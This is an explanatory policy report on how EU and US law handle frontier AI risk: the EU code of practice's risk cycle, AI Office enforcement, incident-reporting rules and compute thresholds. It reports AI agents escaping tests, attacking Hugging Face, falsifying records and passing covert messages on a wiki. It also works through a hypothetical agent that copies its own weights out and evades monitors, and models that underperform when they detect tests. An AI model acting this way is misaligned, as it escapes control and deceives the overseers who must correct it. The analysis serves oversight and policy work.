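The code prescribes a cycle in which a company identifies risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable, reduces them if they are not, and then starts again. A signatory must complete the full cycle before it puts a model on the market. It must also run lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as when training reaches a given amount of compute. The signatory describes its methods in a safety framework and sends an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules.

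Suppose a company has trained a coding agent that can work alone for a day at a time. The steps below come from the code, but the company and its figures are hypothetical.

Identification begins with an open search for anything that could seriously harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. Whatever the search turns up, the company must also assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents;
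- loss of control;
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The company therefore cannot skip loss of control even if it thinks the danger is remote. It writes scenarios for each risk, and in one of them the agent copies its own weights from the company's servers to a rented machine. The code lists factors that could make such an event more likely, including an ability to evade oversight, a tendency to collude with other AI systems, and weak security.

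To analyse the scenario, the company gathers outside evidence, such as reports of the Hugging Face attack, and tests the model. The tests must reveal the full extent of the model's capabilities, so testers need good tools, enough computing power and access to a version with few safeguards. Testers must also guard against the model deliberately performing badly because it has detected the test. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the company has looked for some and found none, or the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed.

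The company builds a replica of its network and instructs the agent 100 times to copy its weights out. The agent succeeds 14 times. The company also sets the agent 1,000 ordinary tasks to see whether it tries to escape without being told to, and it never does. However, if an event does not occur in *n* independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence, which here is 3 in 1,000. An agent that performs a million tasks a day could then make up to 3,000 escape attempts daily.

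The company must next estimate the probability and severity of the harm. It can express these estimates in words or numbers, and the code gives the example of "probability: unlikely" combined with "impact: high". Companies therefore don't have to invent a precise probability, but two companies may mean quite different things by "unlikely".

To decide whether the risk is acceptable, the company compares its results with tiers that it has defined itself. These have nothing to do with the Act's tiers of use. They rank what a model is able to do, and for loss of control they might look like this:

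| Company's tier | Successful escapes in 100 instructed attempts | Company's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 20 | Release with ordinary safeguards |
| 2 | 20 to 59 | Release only with strict isolation and monitoring |
| 3 | 60 or more | Do not release |

With 14 escapes, the model is in tier 1. But the code also requires a safety margin to allow for later improvements to the model, tests that missed something, and safeguards that fail. If the company assumes that better tools could double the success rate, it must plan for 28 escapes, which puts the model in tier 2. A rival with the same model and results might add a margin of only five, for a total of 19, and release the model with ordinary safeguards.

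The more cautious company now has to reduce the risk. It confines the agent to an isolated environment, monitors its written reasoning and offers it at first only to customers it has vetted. Then it goes back to the beginning of the cycle and checks, among other things, whether the model can get round the new safeguards. Suppose the monitor catches 24 of every 25 attempts. The chance that an attempt both succeeds and goes unnoticed is then:

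0.28 × 1/25 ≈ 1.1%

This multiplication is valid only if the monitor is as likely to catch skilful attempts as clumsy ones. That is doubtful, because a model that is good at escaping may also be good at hiding. The company should therefore allow for a higher figure before deciding to go ahead.

Finally, the company sends the AI Office a report that explains why it considers the risk acceptable and what would change that judgment. The report is due by the day of release, but the company does not have to wait for approval before releasing the model. The office can let a company acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 working days later if it sends the main reasons at once. For its most capable models, the company must normally update the report every six months, and sooner if an incident or near miss undermines its reasoning.

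### Who decides what is acceptable

Under the code, a signatory that finds a risk unacceptable must stop developing, selling or using the model until it has reduced the risk. But each signatory sets its own threshold for unacceptable risk. It must define and justify risk tiers that are measurable, refer to the model's capabilities and include at least one level the model has not reached. The code provides no figure for determining whether a cautious company or a less cautious rival chose the right safety margin.

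There is a reasonable case for this approach, because the regulator does not know the right threshold either, and a number fixed in 2025 could have become outdated. Signatories must also keep up with the state of the art, so better methods at one company should in time raise what the AI Office can expect of the others. But a company racing its competitors gains from choosing a small safety margin, and the company itself makes the initial case for that choice.

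The code tries to offset this pressure inside the company. A signatory can satisfy the code by, among other things, making an executive who does not also run research or products responsible for monitoring risk, and having a board committee oversee the whole process. The European Commission's legal analysis *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) found that this division of responsibilities was the part of the commitment that most needed clarification, and supplied a detailed checklist. Such an executive can question a margin, but the company makes the final decision unless the AI Office challenges it.

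### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for AI models since 2 August 2026. The high-risk rules were due to apply from the same day, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation 2026/1744, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Omnibus left the duties for advanced models in force. Until December 2027, the EU can therefore enforce the model rules, which it added late in the negotiations, but not the high-risk rules, around which it designed the Act.

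During the first year, when companies had duties but the office had no formal powers, the office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, these dialogues remain the "first tool of choice", and formal powers are reserved for cases where dialogue is not enough.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the requests covered how companies stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how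 much access outside evaluators get, and how companies monitor a model after release. The office did not write to every developer about safety, because it was already in close contact with some. It separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

By mid-October the office had also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the office judged these insufficient, according to Euronews reporting cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

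*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations of both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, since they happened during testing.

### Whether the model rules close the gap

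As written, the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models address most of the objection that risk-tiered law misses loss of control. The rules apply regardless of a model's intended use, and the code of practice requires companies to examine a model's capabilities, behaviour and setting, using rough estimates where probabilities are unknown. Critics doubt that the definition of systemic risk, the code and the AI Office are strong enough for the rules to work in practice.

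Ebers's complaint about vagueness matters less for companies that have signed the code, because they do not have to work out whether loss of control meets the three conditions in Article 3(65). A company that has not signed could argue that the binding articles never mention loss of control. But it would have to counter Recital 110 and the European Commission's enforcement announcement, which names loss of control among the risks that developers must address.

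Vagueness is a bigger problem for risks outside the four that the code lists. The Commission's announcement puts threats to fundamental rights alongside those four, but the code leaves each company to use its open search to decide whether its model poses a systemic risk of that kind. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Euronews (2026) that the Commission should not spend all its enforcement resources on cyberattacks and loss of control, and that enforcement "should not be headline-driven". Her concern is close to the opposite of the worry that EU law neglects loss of control, and both concerns compete for the time of a small staff.

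Some vagueness is also useful, because a definition that does not list particular dangers can cover new ones without a new law. The drafters recommended reviewing their chapter regularly, for example every two years. The drawback of vagueness is that companies face penalties under a term whose meaning the regulator is still working out.

Signing the code is voluntary, but Article 55 binds every developer of a model with systemic risk. A company that does not sign must show that it meets the same duties in another way. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and Meta as the most prominent developer that has not signed. Under the Commission's guidelines, signatories can expect more trust, and other developers can expect more requests for information. This gives companies a reason to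 sign, though perhaps not a strong one for those with large legal departments.

OpenAI signed the code a year before its agents attacked Hugging Face. The code commits signatories to isolate their models and to treat near misses as a possible reason to reassess the risk, yet the tests continued after OpenAI saw agents reach the internet in May. The code may still have helped, since nobody knows what the company would have done without it. But the incident suggests that a company can have sound written procedures and still contain its models poorly, and that somebody outside the company needs to check. An open letter from three European civil society organisations, which Uuk summarises, also calls for outside verification. Its signatories, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argue that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should build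 the capacity to verify those declarations, including claims about compute and test results.

That capacity is small. In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people. Three days later, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. But a late September New York Times article, cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), still put the AI safety unit at about 40. The reports may count different teams, or many of the new staff may not have started by then. If 40 people supervise the 5 to 15 companies the drafters had in mind, there are about three to eight people per company. They would have to judge the security, frameworks, test results and incident reports of companies that employ thousands.

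The drafters largely agree with this criticism. In 2025 they called for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole, along with higher pay and faster hiring, and warned that nobody in the office had the job of following developments at the frontier. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, as Christoph notes. The Omnibus has added to the office's work by making it responsible for many products that developers build on their own models. The Commission points to outside help from the 60 experts on the Scientific Panel and from an Oxford professor who now advises the office on testing. The office can appoint panel members to evaluate a model, so it does not have to do all the technical work itself.

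A small office can still have influence if companies expect it to act. Christoph draws a comparison with the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened its first case within months and fined nobody in the first year, but platforms began to take their duties more seriously. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because the team behind those cases was larger and more experienced, and frontier models change faster than platforms do. Under the code, a developer would normally revise its report on a leading model twice a year, so a slow investigation could end with findings about a model that the company has already replaced.

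## Unreleased models and reportable incidents

OpenAI was still testing the models that attacked Hugging Face, and it never meant to release the one that led the attack. European product law normally begins to apply when a company places a product on the market, meaning it supplies the product there for the first time. An AI model with an internet connection can harm people outside the company before then. The rule is a sensible starting point for products like toasters, because a prototype can injure only the people who work around it, and workplace safety law already protects them.

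The danger can arise at several stages. During training, developers let models practise with real software tools, and a model may learn to exploit weaknesses in them. During safety tests, developers often weaken a model's safeguards to find out what it can do. The company's engineers may also use the model to write code, which can give it access to servers, security systems and the weights of other models. American laws call this *internal use*, and it can go on for months before the model is released to customers.

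Proposals for incident reporting were slow to cover unreleased models. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) put frontier AI in the same class as civil nuclear power and aviation, but its mandatory scheme covered only incidents after deployment.

### Two readings of the AI Act's scope

On the narrow reading, the AI Act does not cover most of these stages. Its model rules bind providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before that point. Under Recital 97, the rules should also not apply to a company's own model used purely for internal processes, provided these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. OpenAI's research model fits that description well, at least up to the point when it broke into a third party's servers.

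Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, point out that the EU Court of Justice interprets a provision by its aims and context as well as its wording. Under this purposive reading, the context gives some support to a wide scope. Article 55 requires developers to assess the risks of developing a model as well as those of selling it, which would be odd if the law applied only after development had ended. Bastians and Herbosch also report one view that a developer planning to sell a model in the EU must already follow the rules while building it, although the Commission cannot enforce them until the model is on sale.

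They also show how the Hugging Face attack could come under the Act even though an unreleased model led it. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, after the incident had begun but before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes harm that an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to, so Sol did not have to be the main attacker. If the incident came under the Act because of Sol, a useful report would have to describe every model that played a significant part, including the unreleased one.

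This argument depends on the fact that OpenAI happened to use a model it was about to sell. If it had run the same test with the research model alone, it could have argued that it had no obligation to the AI Office, even though the same servers would have been hacked. Bastians and Herbosch would extend reporting to purely internal models that have a foreseeable and substantial impact in the EU, but they are unsure whether the Act's text allows it.

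The Commission can fine a model's provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company facing a fine that large would argue that it could not have foreseen a duty based on a purposive reading, and a court might well agree. That reading is therefore probably a better basis for asking questions than for imposing penalties. In September, Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the EU considered its existing powers sufficient, while legal experts questioned how far they reach.

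Most of this dispute does not arise under the American texts. A developer that reports an incident under California's SB 53 must state whether it involved internal use, and the FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk to include risks from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment". In the United States, the argument is mainly about what counts as an incident.

### The case for leaving internal research alone

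Objections to regulating AI development have already shaped California law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a prominent AI bill in 2024, saying it would curtail innovation, CalMatters reported. When SB 53 followed, the Chamber of Commerce, the industry group TechNet and OpenAI opposed it, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. They argued for a national policy instead, which is an objection to state regulation and largely leaves open whether AI development should be regulated at all.

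A better argument applies to internal research in particular, because safety researchers provoke failures deliberately. To learn how a model escapes from a closed environment, a team has to build one and let the model try. If every escape led to a legal filing, the team would have a reason to run fewer or gentler tests, and the company would learn less about its own models. Research also changes from day to day, and a laboratory that runs thousands of experiments cannot ask a lawyer about each one.

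SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act partly address this problem by exempting deception that occurs in a test designed to elicit it. The FRONTIER Act has no such exemption for loss of control, so it is unclear whether a developer would have to report a model that was asked to break out of a deliberately weak environment and did so. Congress could settle this with one more clause. Exempting all tests would be a mistake, because the exemption would cover incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. The agents responsible were in an OpenAI test of hacking skill that was not designed to elicit attacks on a real company.

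The other main objection is that a detailed account of a failed training run could reveal methods that were expensive to develop. A government office that held such accounts from every leading developer would also be an obvious target for spies. To address this concern, the California Legislature exempted incident reports and assessments of internal use from the state's public records law. New York has done the same for the incident reports that developers must file from January 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Under the FRONTIER Act, only officials with a specific need could read the reports.

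None of these rules can prevent a leak, and the more fully a law protects secrets, the less anyone outside the government can learn from the reports. California's emergency office may pass a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and certain state agencies, but not to another developer whose models may have the same fault. The public gets an annual summary of combined figures.

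Reporting an incident under SB 53 is little work for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. The report needs only a date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and a note on internal use. The objection about burden is stronger against duties to assess internal risks continuously, because those take up researchers' time.

### "Serious incidents" in the EU

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a developer whose model has systemic risk must tell the AI Office about any serious incident "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to any of these harms:

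- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition refers to an AI system, not a model. Lawmakers wrote it when the Act dealt only with systems that had an intended purpose, and they left it unchanged when they added the rules for models. It works well for a program that reads medical scans, because if the program misses a tumour, there is a product, a hospital that used it and a patient who was harmed. An escaped model may have no product or user, and the first sign of trouble may be an entry in a server log.

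The Hugging Face attack does not clearly meet any of the four conditions. Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure under EU law. The public record shows no sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights. Bastians and Herbosch explain that "property" in this part of the Act appears to mean physical objects, so the attack probably does not count as harm to property either. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, explicitly includes intangible property.

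The European Commission has tried to fill the gap with its guidelines on general-purpose models, which extend "serious incidents" to serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure, such as cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of model parameters. The code of practice uses similar wording and requires signatories to report if their model's involvement led, even indirectly, to such a breach. The Commission's separate draft guidelines of September 2025 explain incident reporting for high-risk systems but do not cover the duty for models.

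Bastians and Herbosch think a breach "related to the model" includes attacks by the model, though the wording could mean only attacks on it. A model that exfiltrates itself carries out the breach, and the code already lists cyberattacks carried out with a model's help among the risks developers must address. They are less sure what makes a breach serious. In the Hugging Face case, they point to the 1,200 agents involved, the controls the agents got around and the records some of them falsified. These are reasonable signs, but a company would have to guess how many agents or falsified records are enough.

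Neither the guidelines nor the code binds a court. The Commission says it will base its enforcement on its guidelines, so a developer that ignores them takes a risk, but it could still win a case on the Act's narrower wording. Even if the Commission's reading prevailed, another gap would remain. The code sets reporting deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. There is no obvious deadline for reporting a model that behaves in ways nobody intended but causes no breach or measurable harm, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes.

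### "Critical safety incidents" in American law

SB 53 has four categories of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

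Companies therefore have to report theft and loss of control only after someone has been hurt. This threshold spares them from reporting false alarms, and an injury is easier to establish than a danger. But it also delays the warning until officials can do little with it. Suppose a criminal group copies a model's weights in January and uses them in June to disable a hospital's equipment, killing a patient. SB 53 requires a report only after the death, although investigators who learned of the theft in January might still have found the thieves and warned hospitals.

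California's bill gives a developer 15 days to report a qualifying incident, according to a state Assembly committee's analysis. New York's law allows 72 hours, but it also counts theft and loss of control only if they cause injury. The Illinois bill, which has since become law, requires incident reports too, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

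The FRONTIER Act keeps California's four categories but drops the injury requirement from two of them. Any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights or any loss of control would count as an incident. A catastrophic risk would still count only if it resulted in harm, and deception only if it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $1 million, and each further day would count as another violation. Members of the public could also report incidents confidentially, so an employee or a hacked company would not have to rely on the developer to report them.

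When a reporting period starts matters more than how long it lasts. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents on 20 July, so a 72-hour limit would have expired on 23 July and the EU code's five-day limit on 25 July. By then Hugging Face had already made the attack public. But an OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet, against their instructions, in late May. If that counted as loss of control, and if the FRONTIER Act had been in force, the company would have had to report it about six weeks before the attack, whereas a rule that applies only after harm could not have required a report that early.

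### Three cases under three regimes

The differences are clearest when each text is applied to the same event. In the table, the models are large enough for the laws to cover them, and nobody is killed or injured. The EU entries follow the Commission's reading.

| Case | EU AI Act | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into another company and does no physical harm | Probably reportable, if a model on the EU market took part | Not reportable, unless the damage exceeds $1 billion | Probably reportable, as loss of control |
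| A thief copies a model's weights and does not use them | Reportable, if the Act covers the model | Not reportable | Reportable |
| An internal model deceives its developer's monitoring | Probably not reportable | Reportable only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Reportable on the same condition, or if it also counts as loss of control |

The break-in closely resembles the Hugging Face attack. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that Californian officials concluded that the attack fell below their state's threshold. Some of the agents falsified records of what they had done, however, and a prosecutor could argue that this was deception of the kind SB 53 covers. The prosecutor would also have to prove that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe,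 which is difficult when the agents were trying to pass a test.

Disagreement is sharpest over the theft. The Commission's guidelines give the exfiltration of a model's parameters as an example of a serious breach, so a developer could hardly dispute that the theft was serious. It could still argue that the Act does not cover unreleased models. That would be a strange result, because thieves have the most to gain from stealing a model that is not for sale.

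Deception is the hardest case for all three regimes, and it may also be the one safety researchers most want to hear about. In the EU it may not be reportable, because a model that misleads its monitors has not necessarily breached any computer system and has not yet harmed anyone. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act do address deception, but their test requires the developer to judge how far an event has raised the risk of catastrophe. A model that edits a log to hide a skipped step probably does not meet that test, while one that edits the same log to hide a copy of its own weights probably does. Most real cases would fall between these two, and a company that did not want to report could usually find an honest expert to say that the risk had not risen materially.

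### What companies told the AI Office in 2026

OpenAI's disclosures to the AI Office in 2026 do not follow a clear rule. The company reported the Hugging Face attack but not a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of Ruby software, with hundreds of packages. Some of these packages tried to steal users' credentials. Bastians and Herbosch wrote in October that OpenAI had not said whether it told the office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

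In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there, mostly to pass messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September and filed a report with the Commission. According to The Next Web, a Commission spokesperson would not say when the report had arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the requirement to report without undue delay. The agents stole nothing from the wiki, and nobody has shown that they did measurable harm there.

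OpenAI thus reported an incident that appears to have been harmless and left out one that involved attempted theft. Bastians and Herbosch think that legal uncertainty may partly explain the silence about RubyGems. This seems fair, since a package library does not look like critical infrastructure, and a company could doubt whether uploading malicious packages amounts to a serious breach. Publicity may also have mattered more than the definitions, because outside researchers had found the agents on the wiki and Hugging Face had announced its own breach. Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report.

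The Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October could clarify the law. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the inquiry as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. If the Commission opens formal proceedings and a company challenges them, the EU's courts may have to choose between the narrow and the purposive readings. Until then, the office can see only what developers send it and what others happen to find, and none of the existing monitoring detected the agents on the German wiki.

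### California's order and the proposed amendments

The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, required state agencies to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws by 16 November. The recommendations were to include a new definition of critical safety incidents that would cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents" and the incidents that large developers had recently reported.

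The agencies' recommendations appeared on 18 November. According to the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they call for wider incident reporting and for independent checks during model training and development as well as after release. SB 53 will not change unless the legislature amends it.

LawAI, a legal research institute that has also published Bastians and Herbosch's analysis, drafted more specific changes in *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*. It would make several events reportable whether or not they cause harm:

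- unauthorised access to the weights of an unreleased model, or their theft or alteration;
- a model's circumvention of its developer's controls;
- a cyberattack that a model carries out autonomously;
- damage to critical infrastructure, or disruption of it.

The advantage of this list is that companies can observe each item on it. An engineer can usually establish whether a model got around a control, but nobody can say with confidence whether this made a catastrophe materially more likely. The drawback is that the list could require too many reports. Coding agents often get around small restrictions, for example by using a different command when the usual one is blocked, and on a literal reading each case would be reportable. An office that received thousands of such reports could easily miss an important one. The legislature would need to limit the item about getting around controls to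 those that protect security or oversight, which would bring back some of the judgement that LawAI wants to avoid.

LawAI would also require developers to report *near misses*, meaning events that could have caused harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also includes near misses in its definition of an incident. Such reports can reveal new dangers and show whether safeguards work, long before there are enough accidents to study. Under LawAI's wording, a developer would have to report a near miss only if the developer itself thought it mattered to public safety, public health or national security. This protects honest companies from being punished for a wrong guess, but makes the duty hard to enforce, because the state would have to prove what a company believed.

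Officials may learn little even from a prompt report. SB 53 gives California's emergency office no power to demand a technical investigation or a second report. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) also criticizes the state laws for requiring a report without specifying what investigation must follow or what evidence the company must keep. When an incident involves AI agents, investigators need the agents' messages, their written reasoning and the exact versions of the models, and a company that has not kept these cannot reconstruct them later. LawAI proposes letting the office compel records and testimony, examine systems with the help of outside experts and publish its findings. The proposal would also require developers to keep evidence for five years.

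GovAI's brief also calls for independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents, including near misses. It adds that developers should have to plan fixes for what went wrong, and that someone should check that they have made them. The outside researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and no legal power to demand anything. The FRONTIER Act would not have helped them much. It would require officials to review every report from a developer, but its reporting section gives those officials no power to question the people involved.

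LawAI's last proposal covers dangers that have not yet caused an incident. Large developers already send California summaries of their assessments of internal use, but the law requires them to submit only the assessments they choose to carry out, so a company that assesses less thoroughly has less to disclose. LawAI would replace the summaries with quarterly reports on every category of catastrophic risk and on the risks of automating AI research. The FRONTIER Act would also require summaries about internal use, normally every three months. Under either approach, the documents would be of little use unless someone could check their contents, which takes more work than reading incident reports.

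All of these duties would also fail to cover some models if they applied only above a training-compute threshold, so LawAI would attach them to the developer instead.

### Whether mandatory reports reward concealment

A reporting duty asks a company to supply evidence against itself. A company that considers only its own costs will stay silent if:

cost of reporting > probability of discovery × penalty for concealment

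Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that hides an incident for 100 days could be fined up to $100 million. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the expected penalty is $10 million. If reporting would cost the company $30 million in lawsuits and lost contracts, hiding the incident is cheaper. A legislature could make reporting the cheaper choice by raising the chance of discovery above 30%, more than tripling the fine, or bringing the cost of reporting below $10 million.

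Aviation encourages reporting mainly by reducing the risk to the person who reports. In the United States, pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can report mistakes in confidence to a NASA system that removes their names. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend a pilot's licence, normally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. Operators must report accidents and certain serious incidents to a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, which can compel evidence. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, much of aviation's safety record is due to the systematic study of past accidents and incidents.

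The aviation model combines a duty to report the worst events with protection for people who report the rest, so it does not support replacing mandatory reports with voluntary ones. Wei and Heim's review of nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries also considers both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels, and treats the choice of whether reports go to a regulator or another government agency as an important part of the design. A developer might tell a body like NASA things that it would not tell a regulator that can fine it.

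Several writers have proposed similar protection for AI companies. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests shielding them from liability that arises from their reports. It also suggests a kind of bond, which companies would pay in advance and get back gradually as long as they took part in good faith. Under the EU code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it does not protect the company from sanctions. Bastians and Herbosch propose that the AI Office treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and monitor them instead of punishing them. GovAI would test such arrangements in pilot schemes first, which seems wise because little is known about how AI companies would respond.

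The comparison with aviation has limits. A pilot mainly fears losing a licence, and the regulator can promise not to take it away. An AI company also fears how its customers, its investors and the people its model has harmed will react, and a regulator has no power over most of this. If a company had ignored repeated warnings before an incident, a full amnesty would also excuse the negligence that the law is meant to discourage. A better rule would protect the report itself but leave the company answerable for what it did beforehand, much as aviation regulators refuse to waive penalties for deliberate violations.

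Incidents are also less likely to be discovered than in aviation, where both crews may notice if two aircraft come too close and the controllers have radar records. When a model misbehaves on its developer's own servers, the developer may be the only possible witness. Protecting employees who report incidents would make discovery more likely without requiring a larger inspectorate.

A safe harbour cannot lead a company to report an incident it has not noticed. If the duty to report begins only when a developer learns of an incident, the developer has a reason not to look for incidents. OpenAI had not switched on its monitoring for the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. LawAI would therefore require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. These procedures would still leave a problem that is peculiar to AI. A company that has to report every escape will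 try to train its models to stop escaping, but the training can respond only to the escapes the company has seen. A later fall in reports could mean that the models have become safer or that they have become better at avoiding detection.

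## Which models and developers the law covers

Lawmakers and researchers have proposed three ways to decide which models and companies the reporting duties in these laws apply to: by the computation used to train the model, by the capabilities it shows in tests, and by the size of the company that built it. The AI Act relies mainly on training compute, while the American texts combine compute with company size.

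### Why lawmakers count operations

The AI Act's rules for the most advanced models normally apply above 10^25 training operations. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. Neither threshold marks a point at which models become dangerous. California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, also used 10^26. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, found nothing in the research literature that ties this figure to catastrophic risk. Most of the bill's supporters defended the figure as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4.

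The main attraction of compute is that a developer can work it out before training starts. Engineers use a simple approximation, in which parameters are the model's weights and tokens are the word fragments it learns from:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would take about 6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold and below the American one. Recital 112 of the AI Act explains that companies reserve computing power well in advance, so they know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will. The FRONTIER Act similarly covers a developer that has only begun to train a large enough model. A law based on test results would apply later, which matters if a model can do damage while it is still in training.

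Toner and Fist, who took part in workshops on the question in 2023 for two American think tanks, added that compute correlates strongly with ability among models of the same type, and that a high threshold exempts small developers. They also expected companies to find ways of counting compute that keep them below the threshold, much as many American bank customers split large payments because banks must report transactions above $10,000.

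Training compute is hard to count, even for a developer trying to do it honestly. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include compute used by one model to write training data for another, or compute lost in a failed run. The FRONTIER Act counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a good score, but its definition of a frontier model does not mention machine-written data or failed runs. If states answer such questions differently, the same model could be a frontier model in one state and not in another.

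### Anthropic's disclosure

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed this on 4 December and added that public estimates had usually been too high. Many of the models used "considerably less", according to the passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong discussion. The same post cites a clarification on Twitter that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

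Those Claude models are therefore not "frontier models" under SB 53. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the law requires a transparency report when a developer releases a new frontier model, so Anthropic would not have to publish one for a model below the threshold. It also would not have to report a critical safety incident that involved only such a model, even if people died. Anthropic itself very probably remains a frontier developer, because "most" implies that at least one of its models was above the threshold. The EU's lower threshold probably covers the leading Claude models, though Kaplan's statement does not give a figure for each.

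The disclosure also weakens the claim that compute is easy to check. One participant in the LessWrong discussion had estimated that a family of Claude models used about 3 × 10^26 operations, but after the disclosure guessed that most of them used fewer than 10^26. A regulator relying on such estimates would have thought SB 53 covered models that it does not. Officials can avoid this mistake only if they can demand the developer's own records.

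It also affects a dispute over Anthropic's draft federal bill, which sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote in October that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he put leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times the threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Four days later, Kaplan's figures showed that some frontier models used less than ten times the threshold. Sacks may still be right that the bill will eventually cover start-ups, because chips get cheaper. But a threshold of 10^26, which would exempt more of them, already misses some frontier models.

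### How quickly a fixed threshold erodes

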